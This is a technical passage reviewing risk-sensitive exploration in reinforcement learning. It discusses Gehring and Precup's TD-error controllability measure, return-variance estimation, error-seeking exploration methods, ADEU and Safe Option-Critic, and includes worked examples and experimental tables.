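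Sutton and colleagues also assume that the agent's transitions are independent samples and that the learning rates shrink towards zero. A real agent learns from consecutive steps, often with constant rates.

The most important limitation of the convergence result is that it applies only to a finished policy, not to one that changes as the agent learns from the estimates. The purpose of estimating C is to influence the agent's actions, which changes the policy and therefore Q, the TD errors and C itself. Gehring and Precup say that a guarantee for this case would require the policy to change smoothly and slowly compared with the estimates. For the agent to end up with the best policy, the contribution of controllability would also have to fade over time. They consider this approach impractical and do not pursue it.

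### Deterministic environments

With Sarsa, C often does not reach 0 even in a deterministic environment, because an exploring agent chooses its next action partly at random. Gehring and Precup seem to imply that C does reach 0 there when they remark that the mean absolute TD error stays above 0 unless the environment is deterministic.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge in a deterministic environment. In the next cell it will explore 10% of the time, choosing among four actions with equal probability. One action takes it over the edge and is worth 100 less than the others, which are equally good, so the robot has a 2.5% chance of falling. With exact values, the step into that cell has a TD error of +2.5 if the robot then stays on the ledge and −97.5 if it falls, which makes C −4.875.

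An algorithm called Expected Sarsa removes this source of variation. It replaces the value of the next action with the average over all the actions the policy might take:

δ = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′)Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues point out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that the updates then have no variance in a deterministic environment. Once the values are exact, C is 0 everywhere, including on the ledge. The extra computation is an average over all actions at every step, and the helicopter agent has 256 actions.

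Which version of δ is better depends on whether the agent will keep exploring in use. C should include the risk of falling off the ledge if it will, but not if the designer will switch exploration off, because the robot will then never take the fatal step. Including the agent's own choices can also make the agent avoid states where those choices matter, as an agent using Sarsa avoided a junction in the previous section. A designer can use one version of δ to learn the values and the other to learn controllability.

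Expected Sarsa does not help if the agent cannot tell two states apart. Sutton and colleagues give an example with two starting states, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always to 0. Nothing is random after the start, but both states have the same features, so the agent has to give them the same value. The best estimate is ½, which gives every first step a TD error of +½ or −½. More data will not reduce these errors, but a feature that distinguished the two states would remove them.

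### A corridor with one noisy cell

The timing of the warning is a bigger problem. In a corridor of four cells that leads to a goal, for example, suppose the agent can only move forward, rewards are not discounted, and a step normally earns −1. Leaving cell 3 instead earns a reward drawn uniformly from −12 to 10, as on the slippery patches in Gehring and Precup's grid world. The average is still −1, so the exact values of moving forward from cells 1 to 4 are −4, −3, −2 and −1.

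When the agent leaves cell 3 with a reward r, the TD error is r − 1 − (−2) = r + 1. This error is uniformly distributed between −11 and 11, so its average absolute value is 5.5 and C is −5.5. When the agent enters cell 3 from cell 2, the TD error is −1 − 2 − (−3) = 0, so C is 0. The reward and the next cell are certain, and the value of cell 3 is already an average over everything that may happen there. The one-step measure therefore does not indicate the danger at the border, where an agent with a choice could still turn away. It drops only once the agent is inside the noisy cell and has to leave it.

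The same applies to the grid world, where every move out of a slippery cell has the same random reward, except for an attempt to leave the grid. With exact values and no noise from the agent's own choices, the controllability bonus would lower all four actions in an interior slippery cell by the same amount and leave the actions elsewhere unchanged, so it could not change any decision, however large ω was. Yet the bonus did help Gehring and Precup's agent in the grid world.

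Errors in the value estimates probably explain part of this. With a constant learning rate, the estimate for cell 3 never settles, because each random reward moves it up or down a little. The value of entering cell 3 keeps changing to follow that estimate, so the step from cell 2 to cell 3 has small TD errors. With α = 0.1, their average size is about 0.87, and C at the border is about −0.87 instead of 0, which would give an agent some reason to take another route if it had one.

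This warning is an artifact of the learning rate. With α = 0.01 it shrinks to about −0.26, although the corridor is just as noisy. If the learning rate falls towards zero, as the convergence proof requires, the warning disappears.

### Looking further ahead

A more reliable approach is to include later errors in the measure itself. Gehring and Precup describe such a version for a task in which several states look the same to the agent. Its update is

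C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(C(s, a) + |δ| − γ₂C(s′, a′)),

where γ₂ is a second discount factor that applies only to controllability. The estimate now approaches −E[|δ₀| + γ₂|δ₁| + γ₂²|δ₂| + …], where δ₀ is the error on the current step, δ₁ the error on the next one, and so on. This is look-ahead controllability. Setting γ₂ to 0 recovers the one-step measure.

With γ₂ = 0.9 and exact values, cell 3 still has a controllability of −5.5, but entering it from cell 2 now scores 0.9 × (−5.5) = −4.95. Entering cell 2 from cell 1 scores −4.455. The scores are negative before the agent reaches the noise, and they become more negative as it gets closer.

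Suppose cell 2 also has a side passage that avoids cell 3 but is two steps longer. Going straight on is worth −3 and the detour −5. The agent will take the detour if 4.95ω is greater than 2, which means ω must be above about 0.4. With exact values, the one-step measure would never make it take the detour.

Looking ahead has two drawbacks. The estimate in cell 1 depends on the estimate in cell 2, which depends on the one in cell 3, so with this simple update the effect of the noise spreads back only one cell per trip through the corridor. The measure also depends more on the policy, because it includes the errors the agent expects to make wherever it goes next.

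Adding up absolute errors also overstates the effect of long stretches of mild noise. If three cells in a row are noisy and γ₂ is 1, the absolute errors add up to 16.5, but the standard deviation of the agent's total reward is only 11, because lucky steps often offset unlucky ones. The gap widens as the stretch gets longer.

### From TD errors to return variance

When the values are exact, squared temporal-difference errors add up to the variance of the return, a standard measure of risk in finance and reinforcement learning.

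Let G be the return the agent actually gets after taking action a in state s, and let G′ be the return from the next step onwards, so that G = r + γG′. Subtracting the predicted value Q(s, a), then adding and subtracting γQ(s′, a′), gives

G − Q(s, a) = δ + γ(G′ − Q(s′, a′)).

The total surprise is the surprise on this step plus the discounted surprise from all later steps. Squaring both sides gives

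(G − Q(s, a))² = δ² + γ²(G′ − Q(s′, a′))² + 2γδ(G′ − Q(s′, a′)).

The last term averages to zero. Once the agent knows the reward, the next state and its next action, δ is fixed, and the average of G′ is exactly Q(s′, a′), because the values are exact. In other words, this step's surprise says nothing about whether later surprises will be good or bad. That leaves

Var(G|s, a) = E[δ² + γ²Var(G′|s′, a′)],

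and applying the same equation to each later step gives

Var(G|s, a) = E[δ₀² + γ²δ₁² + γ⁴δ₂² + …].

*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) proves this relationship for state values. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) proves it for state-action pairs, using the same δ as Sarsa. If the errors in look-ahead controllability are squared and γ₂ is set to γ², look-ahead controllability is exactly the negative of the return variance.

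Here δ should include the randomness of the agent's next action. An appendix to *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, derives a similar equation in which the variance from one step to the next comes from both the state transitions and the agent's new actions. If the agent acts at random, its return varies even in a deterministic environment. Expected Sarsa's errors would leave out the variance from the agent's choice of next action.

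In the corridor, the reward for leaving cell 3 has a variance of 22² / 12, or about 40.3. The three measures for moving forward from each cell are:

| Cell | One-step C | Look-ahead C (γ₂ = 0.9) | Minus return variance (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4.455 | −40.3 |
| 2 | 0 | −4.95 | −40.3 |
| 3 (noisy) | −5.5 | −5.5 | −40.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gehring and Precup write that controllability rises as the values improve, until it reflects only the variance in the return. This is only loosely true of their one-step measure. In cells 1 and 2, the return is as variable as in cell 3, but C is 0.

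### Estimating return variance directly

The equation for the variance has the same form as the one for ordinary action values, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. The agent can therefore learn the variance in the same way as it learns its values. For state-action pairs, with v as the variance estimate, the update is

v(s, a) ← v(s, a) + α′(δ² + γ²v(s′, a′) − v(s, a)).

Sherstan and colleagues call this the direct method. The older, indirect method estimates the average squared return and subtracts the square of the average return. This is correct in principle, but it often requires subtracting one very large number from another. If returns average −1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, the average squared return is 1,000,100 and the variance is only 100. An error of 0.05 in the average return would change the estimated variance by about 100. Sherstan and colleagues suggest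 that the indirect method may be unworkable for helicopter hovering, where the penalty for a crash can be a million points.

Sherstan and colleagues compared the two methods on a chain of four states with random rewards. When the agent learned the values ten times faster than the variance, the direct estimates approached the true variance smoothly, while the indirect ones first dropped well below zero, which is impossible for a variance. When it learned the variance ten times faster than the values, both methods overshot, the indirect one by more. The indirect estimates were noisier even when the agent had the exact values from the start. These were small problems with a separate table entry for each state, and they left learning with features to future work.

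The overshooting supports Gehring and Precup's choice of a β below 1. Jain and colleagues' 2021 method likewise sets the learning rates so that the values settle first, then the variance and then the policy. In their experiments, the method worked best when the rates for values and variance were close and the policy learned much more slowly. A β of 0.1 may therefore be lower than necessary, at least for squared errors, as long as the policy changes slowly enough.

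### When the values are wrong

The derivation needed exact values only to show that the product of this step's temporal-difference error and later errors averages to zero. If the values are wrong, that average may not be zero, and the sum of squared errors can then be too high or too low.

Sherstan and colleagues show that if both the squared error in the values and a term for how the errors vary together are at most ε, the variance equation is off by at most 3ε in any state. This bound applies to a single step, and the discrepancies can add up over successive steps. With γ = 0.99 and ordinary returns, the resulting bound on the error in the variance estimate is about 150ε.

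They also tested the methods with a random error added to each state's value and held fixed. The direct estimates tended to be too high, which makes sense because a wrong prediction produces TD errors even where nothing is random. If an action's TD error is always 3, it adds 9 to the estimate but nothing to the true variance. The indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied so much that their overall error was larger.

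The risk estimate does not always err on the safe side. It was too high in the experiment, where the value errors in different states were unrelated. But neighbouring states in a learned value function often share their errors, and the estimate can then be too low.

An example from Sutton and colleagues shows how inaccurate value estimates can make TD errors understate the variance of the return. From state A, the agent moves to B or C with equal probability. B always leads to a reward of 1 and C to a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The exact values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The first step has a TD error of +½ or −½ and the second has none, so the squared errors add up to ¼, which is the true variance of the return. Now suppose the agent values B at ¾ and C at ¼. Both steps then have a TD error of +¼ if the agent goes through B, or −¼ if it goes through C. The squared errors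 add up to only ⅛, half the true variance, because the two errors always have the same sign. The mean absolute TD error in A also falls, from ½ to ¼.

Ordinary TD learning would eventually correct the values of B and C in this example. But the residual gradient method, which minimizes the squared TD errors, settles on ¾ and ¼. An agent that used it would keep underestimating the variance by half, no matter how much data it collected.

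## Acting on the estimate during exploration

An estimate of controllability makes the agent safer only if it changes what the agent does. Gehring and Precup add the estimate to the action value, so that in each state s the agent picks the action a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a).

Since C is at most 0, the second term is a penalty. With ω = 0, the agent ignores controllability and picks the action with the highest value. As ω grows, the agent gives up more expected return for smaller TD errors.

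Suppose the direct route to a goal has a value of −6 but leads through a noisy area, which gives it a look-ahead controllability of −4.95. A detour has a value of −8 and a controllability of 0. The detour's return is 2 points lower and its expected TD error is 4.95 points lower, so the agent takes it if ω is above 2/4.95, or about 0.40. The direct route scores about −7.5 with ω = 0.3, which is better than the detour's −8, and about −8.5 with ω = 0.5, which is worse. The corridor in the previous section had the same threshold, although its two routes were worth −3 and −5, because the rule depends only on the differences between actions. ω is the number of points of return the agent will give up to reduce its expected TD error by one point.

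Gehring and Precup suggest combining the rule with ε-greedy exploration, so that the agent keeps trying every action. In their version, the random action is never one with the highest score. At the fork with ε = 0.1, an agent with ω = 0.5 therefore still takes the noisy route 10% of the time, and raising ω to 50 would not change that.

A designer who wants to avoid accidents during training should therefore make the random choices depend on C as well. One way is Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its score, so the agent seldom tries actions with very low scores.

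### A grid, two paths and a helicopter

Gehring and Precup tested the rule in three environments. The first was an 18×18 grid with a fixed goal and several slippery patches, where the reward for each move was random. The agent started each episode in a random cell and had 150 steps to reach the goal. It lost 10 points whenever it tried to leave the grid. Gehring and Precup set ε to 0.1, varied ω and the learning rate, and ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each.

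The learned values of C clearly identified the patches. Agents that used them learned faster than agents using plain Sarsa, and their returns varied less. An agent that walks around the patches should have less variable returns, since five steps out of slippery cells give the return a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with the 1 point lost on an ordinary step. The faster learning needs a different explanation, because the patches don't lower the average return. Gehring and Precup say that avoiding noisy areas also makes the value updates less noisy, which probably explains much of the faster learning.

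At every learning rate, the spread at the end of training was smallest for an intermediate value of ω, and that value was nearly the same across learning rates. This result does not show which ω gave the highest average return.

In the second environment, many states produced the same observation, so the agent could not tell them apart. Two equally long paths led from the start to the goal. The agent lost 1 point at every step, and nothing was random. One state on one of the paths had a unique observation. TD errors persist in the states that look alike, so the agent can predict better in the state with the unique observation.

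Because both paths give the same return, a preference for one must come from how the agent learns and explores. Gehring and Precup found that agents using controllability settled on the path with the unique observation sooner. The effect was largest without eligibility traces, which spread each TD error back over the actions that led up to it. With traces, ω = 0.5 still improved on ω = 0, but a very large ω slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

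The third environment was much harder. The agent had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering near a point in random winds. It observed 12 numbers describing the helicopter's position, orientation and motion, and set four controls. Gehring and Precup allowed four values for each control, which makes 256 possible actions. The agent lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the hover point. It also received a penalty for crashing or drifting away, which was larger the earlier this happened.

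They tuned the learning rate for Sarsa with ω = 0 and used the same settings for the cautious agents, which gave plain Sarsa an advantage. Over 50 runs, both versions with a positive ω still kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer. With ω = 50, flight times rose sharply early in training, but the agent remained too cautious and settled on a suboptimal policy.

The helicopter result is the most relevant of the three to safety, because the helicopter could crash and the experiment measured how long it flew while learning. However, the experiment compared the cautious algorithm only with the same algorithm without caution, so it does not show whether another change, such as a lower ε, would have worked as well.

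### When caution speeds up learning

A cautious agent learned faster, which is surprising because optimistic exploration has good theoretical support. Gehring and Precup offer two explanations. First, the gap between good and bad actions is large in the helicopter task, because one bad action can cause a crash while flying takes many good ones. Second, the agent can put off a risky action because it will probably get another chance to try it.

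They did not test these explanations by changing the task, but each suggests a condition to check before using the rule. First, a mistake should do much more harm than a successful experiment does good, especially if it also ends the episode and with it the agent's opportunity to learn. A robot arm that drops a foam block can try again, so caution would mostly waste its time. Second, the agent should be able to return to a choice it has postponed. A drone hovering over a field meets much the same situation every few seconds, but a trading program that passes up an unusual offer may never see another like it.

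A third feature of the helicopter task that probably mattered was the penalty at every step, which depended on the agent's distance from the hover point. This let the agent improve without going anywhere unfamiliar. If the only reward is at the end of a long unfamiliar route, an agent that stays where its predictions are good may never find it.

### Choosing ω

The value of ω needed for cautious behavior differs greatly between tasks. In the two-path task, 0.5 was a moderate setting, while Gehring and Precup used 50 for the helicopter. One reason may be that Q adds up rewards until the end of the episode, whereas one-step controllability covers a single TD error. In a long task, the differences in Q between actions can therefore be much larger than the differences in C.

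Another possible reason is the low learning rate for C, which was 0.002 in the helicopter task. If the agent kept a table, its estimate of C would move only a tenth of the way from 0 to the correct value after 53 visits, so an ω of 50 would have the effect of an ω of 5. Moving 95% of the way would take about 1,500 visits. The effect of a fixed ω can therefore grow during training.

Considering specific choices gives a more reliable starting value for ω than copying one from another task. At the fork, if the agent should accept a detour of 2 points to avoid the noise, ω must be above 2/4.95, or about 0.40. If it should not accept a detour of 10 points, ω must be below 10/4.95, or about 2.0. A few such comparisons often narrow the range enough to search what remains in a simulator.

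An ω that is too high can make the agent behave absurdly. Suppose one of the slippery patches in the grid world touches the edge of the grid. An agent in a cell on the edge can move on, which has a controllability of −5.5, or walk into the edge, which loses exactly 10 points and leaves it where it was. Walking into the edge has a controllability of 0 at first, ignoring exploratory moves. If the agent uses the one-step measure and ω is above 10/5.5, or about 1.8, it will keep walking into the edge until its estimates for that action have become bad enough. Look-ahead controllability would reduce this problem, because the agent would still expect to cross the noisy cell afterwards.

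Jain and colleagues note that one can interpret their objective as maximizing return under a constraint on controllability. In exploration, the designer would set a limit on the average TD error, and the agent would adjust the weight ω to stay within it, as in a constrained MDP. However, an agent within this limit can still do damage if the damage is predictable, because the limit applies only to prediction errors.

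### Lowering ω over time

Because ω = 50 gave a suboptimal result, Gehring and Precup suggested gradually lowering ω where safety is not critical. The agent could then shift towards the best policy once it had learned to fly.

The agent becomes somewhat less cautious even if ω stays fixed, because the TD errors caused by ignorance shrink as it learns. Whether to lower ω therefore depends mostly on the source of the remaining noise. The designer should keep the penalty if the noise comes from gusts of wind that could throw the helicopter into a building, but if it comes from an inaccurate reward sensor, the penalty only keeps the agent away from good routes.

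Lowering ω gradually can still change behaviour abruptly. Suppose ω starts at 1 and the designer multiplies it by 0.99 after every episode. At the fork above, the agent will prefer the detour for 91 episodes and then switch to the noisy route. Because it has been avoiding that route, it may have little recent experience of it. Its estimates of Q and C are least reliable in the places that a lower ω opens up. It is safer to lower ω in stages and let the agent gather data at each stage before going further, with someone watching for accidents.

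### Whether caution changes the learned values

Gehring and Precup write that controllability affects only which actions the agent chooses and that the optimal values are "not polluted" by it. If this is right, a user can set ω to 0 after training and immediately have the best policy the agent has learned about.

The TD error does not contain C, so the claim is correct in that the penalty never enters the value update directly. However, Gehring and Precup used Sarsa for the helicopter and as their baseline in the grid world. Sarsa learns the values of the policy the agent follows, so changing that policy also changes the values.

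In the fork example, suppose there is an earlier state where the agent can either walk to the fork for a reward of −1 or take a safe path worth −8. With ω = 0, the agent would take the direct route at the fork, so walking there is worth −7. With ω = 0.5, it takes the detour instead, and Sarsa learns a value of −9 for walking to the fork, so the agent chooses the safe path. If the user then sets ω to 0, the agent still chooses the safe path, although walking to the fork and taking the direct route would be better.

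The agent can correct this mistake only by exploring. With a learning rate of 0.1, it has to walk to the fork about seven times before that action looks better than the safe path. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 70 visits to the earlier state. A large environment may require many such corrections, and C does not protect the agent while it makes them.

Q-learning would largely avoid the problem. It values the fork by its best action, −6, even when the agent takes the detour, so the value of walking there remains −7. The agent must still try the direct route often enough to learn its value, and a cautious agent will have fewer samples from noisy areas, where it needs more. Q-learning can also become unstable when the agent estimates values from features instead of storing them in a table. The claim that values stay separate from the agent's caution therefore holds best for Q-learning on a small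 problem with enough exploration, whereas Sarsa's values always reflect that caution to some extent.

### Seeking high TD errors

A negative ω makes the agent seek out large TD errors. Several later methods also seek them out, because a large error may mean that the agent has something to learn. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) proposed QXplore, which trains two value functions. The first learns ordinary action values. The second uses the absolute TD errors of the first as its reward, so an agent that follows it goes where the first predicts badly. Each function has its own policy for collecting data, and training mixes the data from both. The first function uses Q-learning, so it can learn from the exploring policy's data without learning that policy's values.

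QXplore was tested on simulated robots and Atari games, with five runs per task. In one task, a running robot receives no reward until it has moved five units forward, which takes several hundred steps. Until then, an agent with correct values for what it has seen has no TD errors and no reason to explore. QXplore still explores because neural networks make errors on unfamiliar inputs, even when the correct answer is always the same. It reached an average reward of 100 after 3,400 episodes, compared with 4,520 for the fastest of three methods with published results. The comparison is imperfect because those methods used a different underlying learning algorithm. QXplore did about as well on this task as random network distillation (RND), a widely used method that rewards the agent for visiting new states.

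The difference from caution is clearest in a variant of this task. The robot receives 0 points per step near the start, loses 1 point per step if it goes further away, and earns 100 points per step after moving five units forward. QXplore did much better than RND because the unexpected penalties produced TD errors that attracted the agent. A cautious agent would have good reason to stay near the start, where it loses no points.

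Late in training, when the main policy was already collecting the reward reliably, the exploring policy often ran up to the reward threshold and stopped short, or jumped back and forth across it. This gave it less reward but larger TD errors. This behaviour provides useful data about where the reward begins in a simulator, but it could be dangerous on a real robot if the threshold were, for example, the edge of a staircase.

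Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Gehring and Precup's method as the safe counterpart to their own and warn that QXplore may be unsuitable where failures have real consequences. They suggest adding constraints, or using the sign of the TD error so that the agent seeks only results that are better than expected. When they tested a signed version on the running robot, it solved the task but performed much worse than the unsigned one.

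Noise is another objection to seeking TD errors, besides risk. In *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, Saglam and Kozat (2022) trained a separate network to push each action in the direction that increases the TD error. They argue that in a deterministic environment with a goal, an agent that always visits the largest error can find the best policy in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. This argument relies on each visit permanently correcting a value, so the agent can move on to the next error. When outcomes are random, a visit may make a correct value worse, and the error never goes away. Saglam and Kozat cite an earlier result that exploration in random environments can take exponentially long, even for an agent that already has the best policy.

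The method closest in form to Gehring and Precup's comes from Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*. Their agent picks the action with the highest

(1 − m)Q(s, a) + mΔ(s, a),

where m is a mixing weight and Δ estimates the largest discounted absolute TD error the agent will encounter from there on. They use the largest error instead of the sum so that the agent does not prolong an episode just to collect many small ones. Dividing the formula by 1 − m gives Q plus a multiple of Δ, which is Gehring and Precup's rule with a negative weight and a different way of looking ahead. The value of m they found by tuning was about 0.35, which corresponds to an ω of about −0.54.

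At that setting, the agent will take a longer route to reach noise. Suppose a quiet route is worth −6 and a longer route through a noisy cell is worth −8, with an expected discounted error of 4.95. The noisy route then scores −8 + 0.54 × 4.95, or about −5.3, so the agent takes it. If the error came from ignorance, the detour would soon improve the agent's estimates and become less attractive. Griesbach and D'Eramo therefore see no need to lower m over time. If the error comes from random rewards, the agent will keep taking the detour. They state that their method does not work in most environments with randomness, and they flattened the moon's surface in their lunar landing task because the agent could not observe the random terrain around the landing zone. With these changes, their agent did better during training than an ε-greedy one in all three test environments.

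A year later, *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) extended the method to continuous actions under the name Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE). One policy now picks the action with the highest expected return, and another picks the action most likely to lead to a large TD error. The agent chooses between the two actions at random, favouring the one that beats the other by more on its own policy's criterion. In ablation tests, this mixing helped more than any other part of the method.

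SEE was added to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tested in eight environments with three kinds of reward each and 20 runs per case. It made little difference when the reward guided the agent at every step, but seemed to help somewhat when the agent received a reward only at the goal. The gains were largest when every action was also penalized, which encourages the agent to do nothing. In a pendulum task with this penalty, SAC without SEE did not reach the goal in any run. SEE did not improve results in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, even with the difficult rewards, and its results were less consistent with TD3 than with SAC. It also roughly doubles the computation.

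The tasks with action costs are also where a cautious agent would probably do worst. Doing nothing has a value of 0 and a controllability of 0, so a positive ω further favors doing nothing. SEE's gains come from the part of the problem that Gehring and Precup's helicopter agent did not face, because that agent received informative penalties from the start.

The choice of sign therefore depends on what causes the errors and how much harm a mistake does. It makes sense to seek errors if the environment is nearly deterministic and a crash only ends a simulated episode, and to avoid them if the noise is persistent and a crash destroys the robot. A designer with a good simulator could use a negative ω in simulation to learn accurate values quickly, and a positive ω on the real robot. The agent would have to relearn its estimate of C in between, because the estimate depends on the policy and on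 how noisy the real robot is.

### Being cautious only where it matters

Even in simulation, seeking uncertainty can be inefficient if one wrong step ends the episode. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) illustrates this with a frozen lake, a 1,500-by-1,500 grid in which a single safe path leads to the goal and every hole ends the episode. If the agent already knows the first half of the path, it has to walk that half without experimenting and explore only from there to learn more. An agent drawn to every unfamiliar cell falls into a hole long before it reaches that point.

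Their method, ADEU, centres the agent's choice on the action its current policy recommends and makes the choice more random where the agent is less certain. The designer can choose how to measure uncertainty, and the lake experiment used the number of earlier visits to the cell. ADEU learned the path to the goal in 4,515 episodes. An optimistic agent that favoured actions with uncertain values needed 16,800, while ε-greedy exploration and a bonus for new states failed to find it.

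In a second version of the lake, some cells did not end the episode but counted as safety violations. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tested ADEU with three rules for when to explore. The averages over five runs were:

| Exploration strategy | Average reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 210 | 0.34 |
| Bonus for new states | 267 | 0.55 |
| Optimism about uncertain values | 12,605 | 0.10 |
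| ADEU, exploring where it has few visits | 59,865 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, exploring where the expected cost is low | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, using both | 19,255 | 0.00 |

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis pretrained the three ADEU agents on a safe policy for the cells next to the unsafe ones. They describe no such pretraining for the other agents, so the low violation rates do not show that ADEU is safer in general. Comparing the three ADEU agents with each other is more informative. The agent guided only by safety had no violations but learned almost nothing, like an agent with a very large ω. The agent guided by both safety and uncertainty also had no violations, and it earned about a third of the reward of the agent that ignored safety when exploring.

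The same approach could reduce the risk from random actions in Gehring and Precup's rule. The agent could use a lower ε in states where C is low, so that it follows its current policy more often there. This would have helped the helicopter agent little at the start of training, when it had no policy worth following, but it could help an agent that starts with a safe policy from a human pilot or a simulator.

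## Training a policy to prefer predictable outcomes

When controllability guides only exploration, the agent stays cautious only while ω is above 0. A designer who wants the finished agent to be cautious can instead add controllability to the objective that training maximizes. Training then makes the policy itself cautious, so the caution remains after exploration ends.

The usual way to do this is with a policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters, θ, and the algorithm repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that raises the objective fastest. At the fork in the previous section, the direct route had a value of −6 and a look-ahead controllability of −4.95, while the detour had a value of −8 and a controllability of 0. If the agent takes the direct route with probability p, the objective is

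p(−6 − 4.95ω) + (1 − p)(−8).

The slope with respect to p is 2 − 4.95ω. With ω = 0.5 it is about −0.48, so training keeps lowering p until the agent almost never takes the direct route.

The caution is now part of the policy's parameters, so the designer can no longer remove it by setting ω to 0 and has to train the policy further to make the agent bolder. The caution also depends on the noise in the training environment, so a policy trained in a simulator without wind is not trained to avoid windy places. The penalty is not a hard safety condition, so the agent may still take a dangerous action if the reward is high enough.

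### Options

Safe Option-Critic applies this idea to options. An option o has three parts: the states where it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability that it ends in each state. A delivery robot might have an option for going to the lift, which can start anywhere on the floor, steers towards the lift and stops at the doors. When an option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

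The method builds on the option-critic architecture, which Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017. Option-critic learns the options' policies and stopping rules from the reward, so nobody has to choose subgoals such as the lift. It is an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates values and the actor uses them to improve the policy.

In the 2021 journal version of Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues argue that such a hierarchy will be safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions. This does not follow when the safety condition is a small one-step TD error. Suppose one option reliably takes the robot to the top of an icy ramp, where every other option is unpredictable. The first option can have TD errors of 0 throughout, because the one-step error does not measure noise in later steps.

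### The objective and its gradient

Safe Option-Critic defines the controllability of a state and option as

C(s, o) = −E[δ²],

where the average covers the actions that the option's policy might take. Training maximizes the average of

Q(s₀, o₀) + ωC(s₀, o₀),

where s₀ is the state in which an episode starts and o₀ is the first option. The gradient that Jain and colleagues derive is the ordinary option-critic gradient with one extra term:

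−ω Σₐ (∂π(a|s₀, o₀)/∂θ) δ²(s₀, o₀, a).

This term makes first actions with large squared errors less likely. For example, suppose the first option can begin with either of two actions. One has a value of 10 and a mean squared TD error of 100, and the other has a value of 8 and a mean squared TD error of 4. The second action scores higher if ω is above 2/96, or about 0.02. The useful values of ω in this work are small because squared errors are often much larger than the differences in value between actions.

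According to the derivation, controllability does not affect the gradient for stopping, so an option still ends when switching to another would bring a higher expected return. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that each option handles its own safety while it runs.

### A penalty on the first step only

The extra term involves only s₀ and o₀, so the agent has no direct incentive to avoid noise later in the episode. In the four-cell corridor from the section on estimation, the noise was in cell 3. An agent that always started in cell 1 would have a controllability of 0 there, and the penalty would be 0 however large ω was.

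The first experiment largely hides this problem because the agent starts each episode in a random cell, so almost every cell is sometimes the first one. The agent also receives the random reward on entering a noisy cell, so when it starts next to the noise, it gets large TD errors if it moves towards the noise and small ones if it moves away. A robot that starts every day at the same charging station would not have such varied starting states. Both versions of the paper acknowledge that the penalty covers only the initial pair and suggest extending it to the whole trajectory.

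The published pseudocode also differs from the gradient by applying the penalty at every step of the episode instead of once. In a 100-step episode, it therefore repeats the update for the first action 100 times. This makes the strength of the penalty depend on episode length, so anyone who reimplements the method should check how often their code applies the penalty before copying a value of ω.

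### Expected and sampled errors

A second weakness is the definition of δ. In the 2018 derivation, δ is the expected reward, plus the discounted value averaged over all possible next states, minus the current value. But the current value is defined as that same sum, so if the values are exact, δ and C are always 0, even in a very noisy environment.

The algorithm instead computes δ from the reward and next state that the agent observes. At the slippery junction from the section on measures, δ is +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. The derivation averages these errors and then squares the result, which gives 0, while the algorithm squares each error and then averages, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9.

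The journal version fixes half of this, because its δ contains the observed reward but still averages over next states. Its definition still gives the slippery junction a controllability of 0, but gives the noisy payout, where every move brings a reward of +5 or −5, a controllability of −25. The algorithm uses the observed next state in both versions, so it does respond to slips.

The algorithm is therefore more useful than the definition it is supposed to implement, but the derivation no longer fully supports it. Jain and colleagues drop the terms for how δ changes with the policy and the stopping rule, which is correct only if δ averages over next states. When δ uses observed next states, those terms generally matter. Suppose an option takes a robot to a loading bay that is open half the time. An open bay is worth 10 and a blocked one 0, so the variance is 25. If the option stops when the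 bay is blocked and another option takes over, the blocked outcome might be worth 6, which would lower the variance to 4. The stopping rule clearly affects the size of the TD errors here, but Safe Option-Critic's updates leave out that effect.

### The 2018 experiments

Jain and colleagues first tested the method in a grid of four rooms with a patch of frozen cells. The agent earned 50 points at the goal and 0 for an ordinary move. Entering a frozen cell brought a random reward between −15 and 15, averaging 0. The agent learned four options, and 20% of its actions were random. Over 200 trials of 600 episodes each, the agent's returns varied less with ω = 0.05 than with ω = 0. It also avoided the frozen cells more often, usually by taking the other hallway.

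The rewards in the frozen cells have a variance of 75, so with ω = 0.05 the penalty for entering one is 3.75 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is about what the agent would lose by reaching the goal eight steps later. A penalty of this size is therefore plausible for an agent that starts next to the patch. However, Jain and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for the two agents, and the cautious agent's critic learned five times as fast. The experiment therefore compares two well-tuned agents and does not isolate the effect of ω.

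In the second task, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. The best tested weight, ω = 0.25, led to faster learning and less variable returns over 50 trials. The task's physics is deterministic, so the TD errors must come mostly from the agent's own random choices and from its coarse features, which divide the pole's angle into only three ranges. The penalty probably favoured situations that the features describe well, which is useful for learning but has little to do with environment noise.

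The third test used three Atari games and a deep-learning version of option-critic, trained on 80 million frames per game. The average scores were as follows, with the standard deviation across games in brackets:

| ω | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
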